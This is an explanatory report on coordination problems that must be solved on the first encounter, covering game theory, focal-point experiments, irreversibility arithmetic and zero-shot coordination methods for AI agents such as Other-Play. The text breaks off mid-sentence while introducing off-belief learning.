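# Which high-stakes AI coordination problems must be solved on the first encounter

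## Coordination between strangers: the basic ideas

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party's best action depends on what the others do and more than one stable outcome is possible. Examples include choosing which side of the road to drive on and finding a friend in a crowd after both phones have died. David Hume wrote about such problems in 1740, and since the 1950s economists have studied them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. These problems now matter to engineers too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that have to share a road, and coding software in which AI agents from different providers work on the same program.

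Most coordination problems recur, so people can settle them by trial and error. Some may occur only once, or go so badly the first time that nobody gets a second try. A small traffic problem can introduce most of the ideas needed to tell these cases apart.

### Two vehicles at a narrow tunnel

Two drivers, A and B, arrive at the same moment at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for one vehicle. They cannot signal to each other, and each can go or wait. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

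| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 (crash) | 1, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 (deadlock) |

Suppose A goes and B waits. If A alone switched to waiting, both would wait and A's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. If B alone switched to going, they would crash. So neither has a reason to change, and the same holds when B goes and A waits. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when no party can do better by changing its action while the others keep theirs. The crash and the deadlock are not equilibria, because either driver would gain by switching alone.

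That leaves two good outcomes and no reason to prefer one of them. Now suppose that both vehicles run the same software and see the same kind of scene. B then reaches the same conclusion as A, so they can only land in the crash cell, if the software is bold, or the deadlock cell, if it is cautious. Making the software smarter does not help, because both vehicles still reach the same conclusion. The vehicles need symmetry breaking, which means getting parties in identical positions to take different, compatible roles. Hayler and colleagues turned this problem into a small computer game after seeing a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other.

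Choosing at random whether to go helps the vehicles only a little. If each goes with probability *p*, the expected payoff to each is 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 10*p*², which reaches its maximum of 1/12 at *p* = 1/12. At that probability, they get stuck about 84 percent of the time, get through about 15 percent of the time, and crash about once in 144 meetings.

A traffic light that shows green at one end and red at the other does far better, because each driver gets a payoff of 1 every time. The light only gives the drivers an external signal on which to base their choices, and carries no information about the tunnel. The game theorist Robert Aumann named this arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

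### Conventions and common knowledge

A traffic light is useless to drivers who do not know that red means stop. Drivers who do know it share a convention: one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each party follows because each expects the others to follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in a 1969 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) goes through it clause by clause. For Lewis, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention when:

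- everyone conforms to it, and everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some other regularity would have served in its place, as driving on the left would serve Americans if they all did it.

The word "recurring" matters because Lewis was describing habits that a population already has. Two drivers from the same country bring such a habit to the tunnel even if they have never met, but two machines from different makers may have no such habit, or each may have its own.

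Lewis also required common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may think nobody else knows. When one student announces it aloud, they all come to know that they all know, although nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

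This requirement is so demanding because each party's reason to act depends on the other's. A will enter the tunnel only if A expects B to wait, and B will wait only if B expects A to enter. But B has reason to expect that only if B thinks A expects B to wait, and so on, with no natural end.

Two parties may fail to coordinate even when they can exchange messages. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described two players who gain by switching together from a cautious action to a better one when conditions are right; a player who switches alone takes a loss. One player learns the conditions, and that player's computer sends word to the other's. The two computers then confirm and reconfirm receipt, with a small chance of losing each message. Rubinstein proved that if the informed player is cautious in ordinary conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which neither player ever switches,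 however many confirmations get through. People rarely reason to that depth, and most meetings go ahead with much less than common knowledge, so theorists have developed weaker versions of the concept. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that parties who can communicate know what to expect from each other.

### Schelling's meeting question

Strangers who share no convention may still have a focal point, an option that stands out enough for them to choose it without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using puzzles he had tried on an "unscientific sample" of people. In the best known, you have to meet somebody in New York City. You haven't been told where, you have no earlier understanding with the other person and you can't reach them, and you know that they are in the same position. A further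 question asks you to guess the time of the meeting, to the minute.

When Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without communicating, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually everyone chose noon. There are 1,440 minutes in a day and thousands of plausible places in New York, so luck cannot explain this. Schelling got similar results from other puzzles. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Seven out of eight people who had to find a fellow parachutist using only a map chose the bridge.

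For strangers to coordinate on an option, it must be unique as well as conspicuous. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. People also seem to do more than name the first thing that comes to mind. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a 1990 experiment in which people asked to name any year often gave their birth year, but most wrote 1990 when they could earn money by matching a stranger.

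So strangers can coordinate without talking, but the meeting question is a poor guide to how reliably they do it. An absolute majority choosing the same place doesn't mean that most pairs would meet, because both people have to choose it. If 60 percent of people go to Grand Central, two strangers picked at random will both be there only 36 percent of the time. The answer also depends on who is asked and when. Schelling suspected that it reflected a sample from New Haven, Connecticut, and *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the question of whether the station still stood out now that trains mattered less.

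Later experiments found that people can fail to use obvious focal points. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 for choosing the same name as a partner from a list of three. Given two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. Given Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, they split almost evenly and matched no more often than chance. Yet when the task was to pick the name that was different, 92 percent picked Shanghai. Students could identify the odd one out, but when trying to match a partner they either did not think of using it or did not trust it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich also discuss earlier work in which Dutch participants tended to choose the odd one out from a list of cities, while English participants, given a similar list, tended to choose the most famous.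 Each group coordinated fairly well on its own, but a mixed pair might well have failed to match.

Schelling's respondents had nothing to lose by going to the wrong place. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether stakes matter by having 288 students play once each for money, choosing between slips of paper marked A and B. When both players earned the same amount for matching, the chance that two random participants matched was 75 percent at £0.50, 72 percent at £5 and 96 percent at £15. That is encouraging, but only for stakes up to £15, and losses such as a crash may work differently. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, found that people coordinated less on the focal point when the game was about dividing losses, and that the effect was strongest at high stakes. Even a 96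 percent match rate means one failure in 25, which is far too many when a failure could mean a crash in a tunnel.

### When interests partly conflict

So far the parties have wanted the same things. In a pure coordination problem they do not care which solution they reach, as long as they reach one together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is two people who want to have dinner together at either of two restaurants:

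| Pure coordination | B at Luigi's | B at Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A at Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A at Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now let A prefer Luigi's and B prefer Fabio's, though each would still rather eat together than alone. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes it a mixed-motive problem:

| Mixed motives | B at Luigi's | B at Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A at Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
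| **A at Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The two equilibria are the same as before, but each now favours one diner. If both diners randomise, with A going to Luigi's two times in three and B one time in three, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They miss each other five times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, less than either would get by giving in to the other's preference. If they instead let a coin toss that both can see decide the restaurant, each expects 3/2.

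Schelling thought that focal points would survive this kind of conflict, because the party who dislikes the obvious solution will often accept it rather than get nothing. Controlled experiments cast doubt on this. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels that work well when payoffs are equal become much less effective when payoffs differ even slightly. Parravano and Poulsen found a similar effect among students. When matching on A paid one player £5 and the other £6, with the amounts reversed for B, the matching rate fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and raising the payoffs to £15 and £18 did not change it. Higher stakes improved coordination only when both players received the same payoff. The students were choosing between bare letters, so a stronger focal point might work better, but it would be rash to count on one.

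The tunnel becomes a mixed-motive problem if going first is worth more than waiting, say 2 to the driver who goes and 1 to the driver who waits. Each driver then has an incentive to look as if they won't stop. A convention can still settle who goes first. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that people who often compete over the same goods may come to let whoever already holds a thing keep it, and "whoever reached the tunnel first goes first" is a similar rule.

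Some mixed-motive problems are not coordination problems. In a single-encounter prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The only stable outcome is mutual betrayal, which is bad for both, and correctly guessing the other's plan does not help either side avoid it.

Sometimes it is sensible to choose a safe fallback, an action with a modest but certain result that does not depend on guessing the partner's convention. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and anyone can catch a hare for 1. Going after the stag is better only if the partner is more likely than not to join in. Waiting at the tunnel is not quite a safe fallback, because two drivers who both wait never get through, but a long road over the hill would be. If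 that road were worth even half a point to whoever took it, it would easily beat the 1/12 that randomising offers.

### Self-play, cross-play and the number of attempts

AI developers use "self-play" to mean training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Suppose a carmaker runs thousands of simulated tunnel meetings between its own vehicles, and the software settles on the rule that the eastbound car goes first. Their different directions of travel break the symmetry between the cars, so they score a perfect 1 every time.

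Cross-play means testing independently trained or built agents together. A rival carmaker has run the same exercise, but its software sends the westbound car first. Its cars also score a perfect 1. When one car from each maker meets in the tunnel, both go and crash if the first maker's car is heading east, and both wait if it is heading west. The average score over the two directions is −5, which neither company could have learned from its own tests.

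Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an independently developed partner without having interacted with them before. A "shot" here is an attempt. The cars from the two makers face this task the first time they meet, as did the strangers bound for Grand Central. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that the partner may also be a person. In the formal version of the problem, designers may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on the answer to a particular game.

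Few-shot coordination is reaching good coordination with a new partner after a small number of encounters. Suppose the same two drivers meet at the tunnel every morning. On Monday and Tuesday both wait, and eventually one backs out. By Wednesday one driver has noticed that the other always waits when heading east, and so drives through. From then on they have a convention, after being delayed on only two mornings. If each had been heading the other way on Monday, both would have gone, and a crash might have left them no second encounter to learn from.

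## What makes a first encounter decisive

If those two drivers had crashed on Monday, other people could still have learned from it, and the road authority might have put up a light by Friday. Only the two drivers had to get it right the first time, so "must be solved on the first encounter" is ambiguous until we specify which set of encounters it is the first of.

### Three meanings of "first"

"First encounter" can mean a first meeting with a particular partner, as when two airline pilots meet an hour before take-off. But airlines have put crews together this way for decades, and pilots who lose their place in a checklist can start it again.

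A first encounter can also be the first case of its kind for anyone. For example, two ferry companies that know each other well after thirty years of sharing a harbour might both switch to crewless boats on the same morning, before anyone else in the world has tried it. If their boats jam the harbour mouth at walking pace, tugs can pull them apart and the companies can try another rule that afternoon.

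A "first encounter" can also mean the only attempt that counts, even if the partner and the task are familiar. Two trapeze artists may have done the same catch four thousand times with a net, but if they miss it without one, they can't try again.

Real cases often mix these meanings. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created, because some feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He points out that this was physically impossible, but people had to decide based on what they knew then. The test was new to everyone and would have been final if the fear had been right, but the scientists who ran it were colleagues, not strangers. The argument that humanity gets only one "first critical try" at controlling a very powerful AI system also rests on novelty and finality,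 and much less on unfamiliar partners.

Zero-shot coordination, by contrast, means only that the partner is unfamiliar. Two cars from rival makers that meet in a car park face a zero-shot problem, but a mistake there would do no more than scratch a door. Experiments on zero-shot coordination therefore address only one part of what makes a catastrophe hard to avoid.

### Four conditions

An encounter is decisive when the parties have to get it right and experience can't help them, either beforehand or afterwards. Four conditions have to hold together:

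1. **No history with the partner.** Neither party has had dealings with the other that would help it predict what the other will do now.
2. **No room to adapt.** The encounter is over before the parties can watch each other and adjust, or negotiate.
3. **No usable lesson or prior agreement.** Nothing that anyone learned or settled in comparable encounters gives both parties compatible instructions that each expects the other to follow.
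4. **Irreversible failure.** If they fail, nobody can restore the position from which they could have tried again.

This is a tool for sorting cases, devised for this report, and not an established test from game theory. Each condition is a matter of degree, so most of the hard judgements are about how much history, room or similarity is enough.

An AI agent that meets a copy of itself has no shared past with it, but could predict much of what the copy will do by considering what it would do itself. Even different models can be fairly predictable to each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a set of experiments with coordination games, found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's even when nothing rewarded them for matching. This similarity helps if the agents need to pick the same meeting place but hurts if they need to take different roles, as at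 the tunnel. A software update can make a shared past less useful, since a car that another driver has met every morning for a year may behave differently afterward.

The other three conditions can hold even when the parties have a history. For example, two climbers who have shared a rope for years might face an emergency that no manual covers, with a second to act. They still get only one attempt, but each has some idea what the other will do. How reliable that idea is depends on how closely the earlier climbs resembled this one. If they have only climbed together on easy days, each may be wrong about what the other does in danger.

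Room to adapt depends on what happens within the encounter. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which one person describes odd shapes so that a partner can pick them out. A speaker may start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" but need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. In one classic experiment, listeners misunderstood only about 2.3 percent of the time, and such failures were rare throughout. These strangers built a shared shorthand within one session with few failures because the long descriptions worked without it.

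Two vehicles that enter the tunnel at walking pace with their headlights on are in a similar position. A crash could still be fatal, but the drivers have room to adapt because the meeting begins with a series of small, harmless moves, and one driver can back out after seeing the other coming. In borderline cases, the parties can communicate, but only slowly or unreliably. Rubinstein's two players could exchange any number of confirmations without getting any closer to acting together. A nuclear crisis that lasts days leaves more room to adapt than one that lasts minutes, though the parties may not be able to use all of it.

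What counts as a "comparable" encounter is harder to pin down, but learning theory offers one precise version. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that has to avoid irreparable mistakes and may ask a mentor what to do. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Write μ(*x*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *x*, and π(*x*) for what the mentor would do there. Then for some fixed number *L*,

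|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

Under this formula, the loss from using the mentor's answer in a different situation is at most proportional to how different that situation is. A lesson from a very similar situation is therefore nearly as good as a fresh one, but its value may fall to nothing as the situations become less alike. Nobody can measure the distance between two international crises, but the formula does show why "has this happened before?" should be answered by degree rather than with a yes or no.

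One past event may or may not be enough to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), drawing on March's work, recommends treating a unique incident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Milder versions of a disaster can also help. Bostrom gives the example of small meteors, which help people estimate the odds of a very large one. Near misses offer a chance to learn with little harm, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from events in which luck averted a failure than from obvious failures.

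A prior agreement matters more than any of these factors. Two strangers who meet at the tunnel at high speed, with no time to react and a fatal crash if they get it wrong, will still get through if every driver in the country knows that uphill traffic goes first. Collision avoidance between aircraft also depends on rules agreed in advance.

Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on who suffers it. Bostrom sorts risks by whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal", and by whether it falls on a person, a locality or the whole world. A fatal crash is terminal for the people in the cars but endurable for the road system, which can get safer because of it. People could in principle undo some other failures, but only over thirty years, which may make them effectively permanent for a company or a government.

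If the other three conditions hold but failure is recoverable, the parties are strangers with no time and no rule. They will often fail, but they can try again, which makes this a few-shot problem. This is one reason to build in ways of reversing failures. For AI deployments whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends keeping options for human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown. Its assessment of 24 countries found that only about a fifth had relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control over deployment.

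### The arithmetic of irreversibility

Suppose that the chance of failure is 1/2 at the first encounter and halves each time after that. If the parties can recover from every failure, the expected number of failures over an endless series is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.

That sounds tolerable. If the first failure ends everything, the relevant figure is the chance of getting through every encounter, which is a product:

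1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

So the chance of ever failing is about 71 percent. The table shows where it comes from, with rounded figures.

| Encounter | Chance of getting that far | Chance of failing at it | Chance that everything ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
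| All later ones | 29.8% | keeps halving | 0.9% |

The first encounter accounts for 50 of the 71 percentage points, and all the others together add 21. The chance of at least one failure is 71 percent whether or not failures are recoverable, but when they are irreversible, a single failure is enough to lose everything.

It also makes one good rehearsal more valuable than perfect learning after the first encounter. If the parties learned perfectly from the first encounter and never failed again, the chance of ruin would fall from 71 percent to 50 percent. If they instead had one harmless rehearsal that taught them as much as a real encounter, their chance of failing the first real encounter would be 1/4, and the chance of ruin would be 42 percent. A rehearsal may not be able to teach that much, particularly when the partner won't take part in it.

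These calculations assume that the parties improve after encounters that go well. When failure is final, those are the only encounters they can learn from. Parties who learned only from failure would still have a 1/2 chance of failing at each encounter, and less than one chance in a thousand of getting through ten. Commercial aviation has a milder form of this problem because accidents are now so rare. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that when people learn only from rare events, "learning only occurs rarely", and it recommends studying how work is done as well as how it turns out.

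Steady improvement may not be enough either. If the chance of failure is 1/2 at the first encounter, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, it falls towards zero, but too slowly. The chance of getting through *n* encounters is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1 percent after 99 encounters and approaches zero, so ruin is certain in the long run.

Plaut and colleagues make this point about machine learning in general. Standard methods aim to bring the average loss per step to zero, which allows any number of harmful mistakes as long as they become rare enough. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and want the total gap between the agent and its mentor to go to zero. They prove that, in general, any method that asks the mentor for help less and less often will almost surely cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided it.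 But if an agent could learn how the mentor decides in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen, it can also learn this in the dangerous setting while asking less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

Neither result is about two parties trying to guess each other's plans, so the guarantees don't apply directly. Both also require a mentor who already knows a good answer, and such a mentor may not exist for the first case of its kind.

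### Learning by a pair and learning by a population

Suppose a thousand pairs of strangers each meet only once, and a failure is terminal for that pair but for no one else. The chance of failure starts at 50% and halves each time everyone hears the latest results. If the pairs meet one after another and everyone hears each result before the next meeting, the expected total is one failure. If all the pairs meet at the same time, it is 500. If a hundred pairs meet each day and everyone hears the results overnight, it is about 100.

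So a population can learn what no pair has the chance to learn, but only if the lessons apply to other partners. What people learn about one partner often doesn't apply to the next. In the experiment with the odd shapes, speakers who got a new listener after six rounds went back to long descriptions and then worked out a new shorthand. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a drawing game in communities of eight. People treated their first few new partners as strangers, but with later partners they gradually began to reuse drawings that had worked before. That study had only four groups, but it still seems sensible for people to find out whether a habit is one person's or everyone's before relying on it with a stranger.

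The economist Peyton Young showed in theory that a population can come to coordinate with very little reasoning. In the model in *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), different players play the same coordination game each time, knowing only part of what earlier players did. Each player usually picks a best reply to that partial record but occasionally makes a mistake. If mistakes are rare enough, the population typically ends up playing one equilibrium almost all the time, without any common knowledge.

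AI agents can also settle on a convention through repeated trial and error. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 copies of a language model at random, and the two agents in each pair had to choose the same name from a list of ten. Each agent could see its own last five interactions but was not told about a wider group. Most early meetings failed, but for three of the four models tested, the whole population used a single name by round 15. Populations of 200 agents, where two agents would seldom meet again, converged at a comparable speed. The agents lost a few points for each mismatch. If each mismatch had instead removed both agents, most of the population would have been gone before a convention could form.

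Population learning cannot help if the first failure is terminal for everyone. Bostrom's claim that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors" is about this case. Population learning also helps much less when many encounters fail together, a particular worry with AI systems because so many are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents in simulated financial markets, and predicts that the risk from shared errors persists however many agents join.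 It leaves open whether this holds outside markets. Similarity also means that a fix for one system may work for all the others, provided it arrives before they meet the same situation.

Learning from earlier failures depends on people reporting what went wrong, and ideally what nearly went wrong. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this as an example for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and the World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only about a quarter of its 24 countries. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of harm that has already happened, but not of near misses. It allows two days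 to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. If a hundred pairs met each day, even a two-day delay in passing on each lesson would raise the expected number of failures from about 100 to nearly 200.

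## Zero-shot coordination as a formal problem

Incident reports help only after somebody has failed. Designers who want their agents to work with strangers the first time must agree on something beforehand, and the formal problem of zero-shot coordination limits what they can agree on. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagined several companies whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic situations that nobody has foreseen, and asked, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

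A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each action, given whatever it may have seen so far. A learning rule takes any game and produces a policy for it. The designers may agree on a learning rule, but each applies it alone, and they can't compare or adjust their policies before the agents meet.

In this problem, the agents also share every reward, so their interests never conflict, and the rules of the game are common knowledge. The designers have no shared names for the actions, so they can't agree on "the lever on the left". This rules out focal points like Grand Central Station, which depend on names and a shared background.

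Researchers had already studied a related problem, ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to join whatever team it finds. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's designer is also trying to make coordination with strangers work, which can change the best choice.

### Scores with a copy and with a stranger

Suppose that designers A and B each train a policy for both roles in a two-player game. Write *A*₁ for A's policy in role 1, *B*₂ for B's policy in role 2, and so on. Let *J* be the total reward that a pair can expect. Self-play training looks for the policies that maximise

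*J*(*A*₁, *A*₂).

The cross-play score puts the two designers' agents together and averages over who takes which role:

½ × [*J*(*A*₁, *B*₂) + *J*(*B*₁, *A*₂)].

For the two carmakers at the tunnel, this gives ½ × (−10 + 0) = −5, compared with a self-play score of 1. Researchers usually estimate cross-play by training the same program several times from different random starting points and pairing the resulting agents. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores means the agents rely on conventions that strangers don't share.

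An average score can hide the failures that matter most when there is only one attempt. Hayler and colleagues describe a small card game in which a cautious policy always earns 8, while some pairs of agents earn 10 in 80 percent of games and nothing in the rest, so both average 8. They therefore count coordination failures separately, which is sensible for any problem where a single failure could be final.

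### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Self-play training always settles on a lever with a reward of 1, because a pair trained together can do no better. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers with that reward, so each training run settles on one arbitrarily. Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If both pulled the lever with a reward of 0.9, they would get 0.9 every time.

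Strangers who choose at random among *m* indistinguishable levers, each with reward *r*, can expect *r*/*m*. With ten levers that each give 1, they can expect only 0.1. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises the best they can expect to 0.9. That lever would be the right choice even if it gave only 0.2.

An agent built for ad hoc teamwork would do badly here if it trained with a population of self-play agents. Those agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so the best response is to pick one of the other nine. The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner's designer also built it to coordinate with unfamiliar agents.

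### Other-Play and its symmetries

Other-Play is the learning rule that Hu and colleagues proposed. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its actions, observations and situations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Write φ for one such relabelling and φ(*A*₂) for the policy *A*₂ after it. Other-Play maximises

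the average of *J*(*A*₁, φ(*A*₂)) over all symmetries φ, each equally likely.

During training, an agent therefore plays with a partner that follows the same plan but may have made every arbitrary choice differently. Suppose *A*₁ and *A*₂ both pull the third of the nine equal levers. After a random relabelling, *A*₂ may pull any of the nine, so their average score is 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so always pulling it scores 0.9, making it the better policy. In practice, a programmer can implement this by giving each agent its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every training round.

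Hu and colleagues also tested the rule on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. Agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and hardly changed the self-play score.

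Other-Play needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. In Hanabi they are easy to find, because swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. But Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) eases the requirement by having agents learn a broader class of symmetries through interaction with the game, although the result depends heavily on the policies used for learning them.

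### When several best policies remain

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best rule that designers could agree on. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a gap in the proof, which assumed that the best Other-Play policies would all be compatible. They formalized the problem as a "label-free coordination game", in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with the labels randomly shuffled, trains a policy on it and sends one agent to play the original game.

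Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Two agents get 1 in each round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. With no way to tell the levers apart, they have to choose at random at first, and they match half the time. If they match, they now have a shared reference point and two good ways of using it: both can repeat their choice, or both can switch. If they miss, they choose at random again. Either plan is worth

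0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play scores the two plans equally, and in experiments it learned each about equally often. If a repeater meets a switcher, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and their expected total is −½. In a population split evenly between the two plans, the expected total for a pair of strangers is 0.

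Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-break. Each designer trains a batch of policies and keeps the one that scores highest on a function all the designers share. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights generated from a shared seed. They proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break is optimal for the label-free problem, but argued that this counts against the problem as a formalization of zero-shot coordination, because designers who can agree on a random scoring function have in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude.

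Some tie-breaks seem less arbitrary, such as "repeat what worked", which many people would choose without discussing it. But no tie-break helps in another of their examples, where one agent has an extra task in a later round. The best Other-Play policies use this irrelevant difference to decide which agent changes levers after a miss. With a stranger, it would be more sensible for both agents to choose at random, but that scores lower on the label-free objective, so an optimal rule never selects it.

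Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a new version of the problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code. The researchers conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and left a formal definition to later work. The line also matters for deciding which real problems are zero-shot. If carmakers may agree in advance that eastbound traffic goes first, the tunnel is no longer a zero-shot problem.

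One worry about the new version is that small differences in programming might make agents incompatible even when their designers share an idea. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) by writing 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative game. They discarded the 11 whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from different runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but it covers one game, and a single team wrote every implementation. Separate teams working from the same brief might interpret it more differently.

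### Cat and Dog: when to trust a signal

The lever game involves no communication. A game called Cat and Dog adds a free signal whose meaning nobody has settled. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on Bob's side on or leave it off, pay 5 to remove the wall, or bail out, which ends the game. Bob can guess or bail out. They share every reward, and Hayler and colleagues use these payoffs:

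| Alice's action | Bob's response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bails out | none | 1 |
| Removes the wall | sees the animal and names it | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light | guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light | guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light | bails out | 0.5 |

Alice and Bob would earn the full 10 if they shared either the convention "on means cat" or the convention "on means dog". If they follow different ones, they lose 10 every time.

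Let *q* be the probability, as Alice judges it, that Bob reads the light as she intends. If Bob is sure to guess, signalling is worth more than removing the wall when

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > 5, which means *q* > 0.75.

So Alice should signal only if she is more than 75 percent sure that they share a convention. If she has no basis for choosing between the two conventions, *q* is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average, so she should take the guaranteed 5.

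Now suppose that Bob sees only the light. Let *p* be his probability of reading it correctly. Guessing beats bailing out when

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0.5, which means *p* > 0.525.

Bob needs less confidence than Alice because the sure 5 points are no longer available when he moves, and his only alternative to guessing is worth half a point. If he is 60 percent sure, he should guess, even though Alice should not have signalled at that level of confidence. Bob's caution also raises Alice's threshold. If he bails out 10 percent of the time regardless of the light, she should signal only if *q* is above 77.5 percent.

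The more reward the safe fallback sacrifices, the less confidence Alice needs to rely on a convention. If removing the wall reduces the reward by *c*, her confidence threshold is 1 − *c*/20, as long as removing it still beats bailing out. She has to be 85 percent sure when *c* is 3, but only 60 percent sure when *c* is 8. These thresholds maximise the average reward, so someone who could not survive a single −10 should demand more certainty. In Hayler and colleagues' tests, many LLM agents signalled without good reason, and mixed pairs scored well below 5.

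### Off-belief learning

Other-Play solves Cat and Dog if it has the right symmetry. Relabelling turns one convention into the other, so each averages 0 and removing the wall wins with 5. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced a method that reaches the same answer without knowing any symmetries. It works by controlling what agents read into each other's moves:

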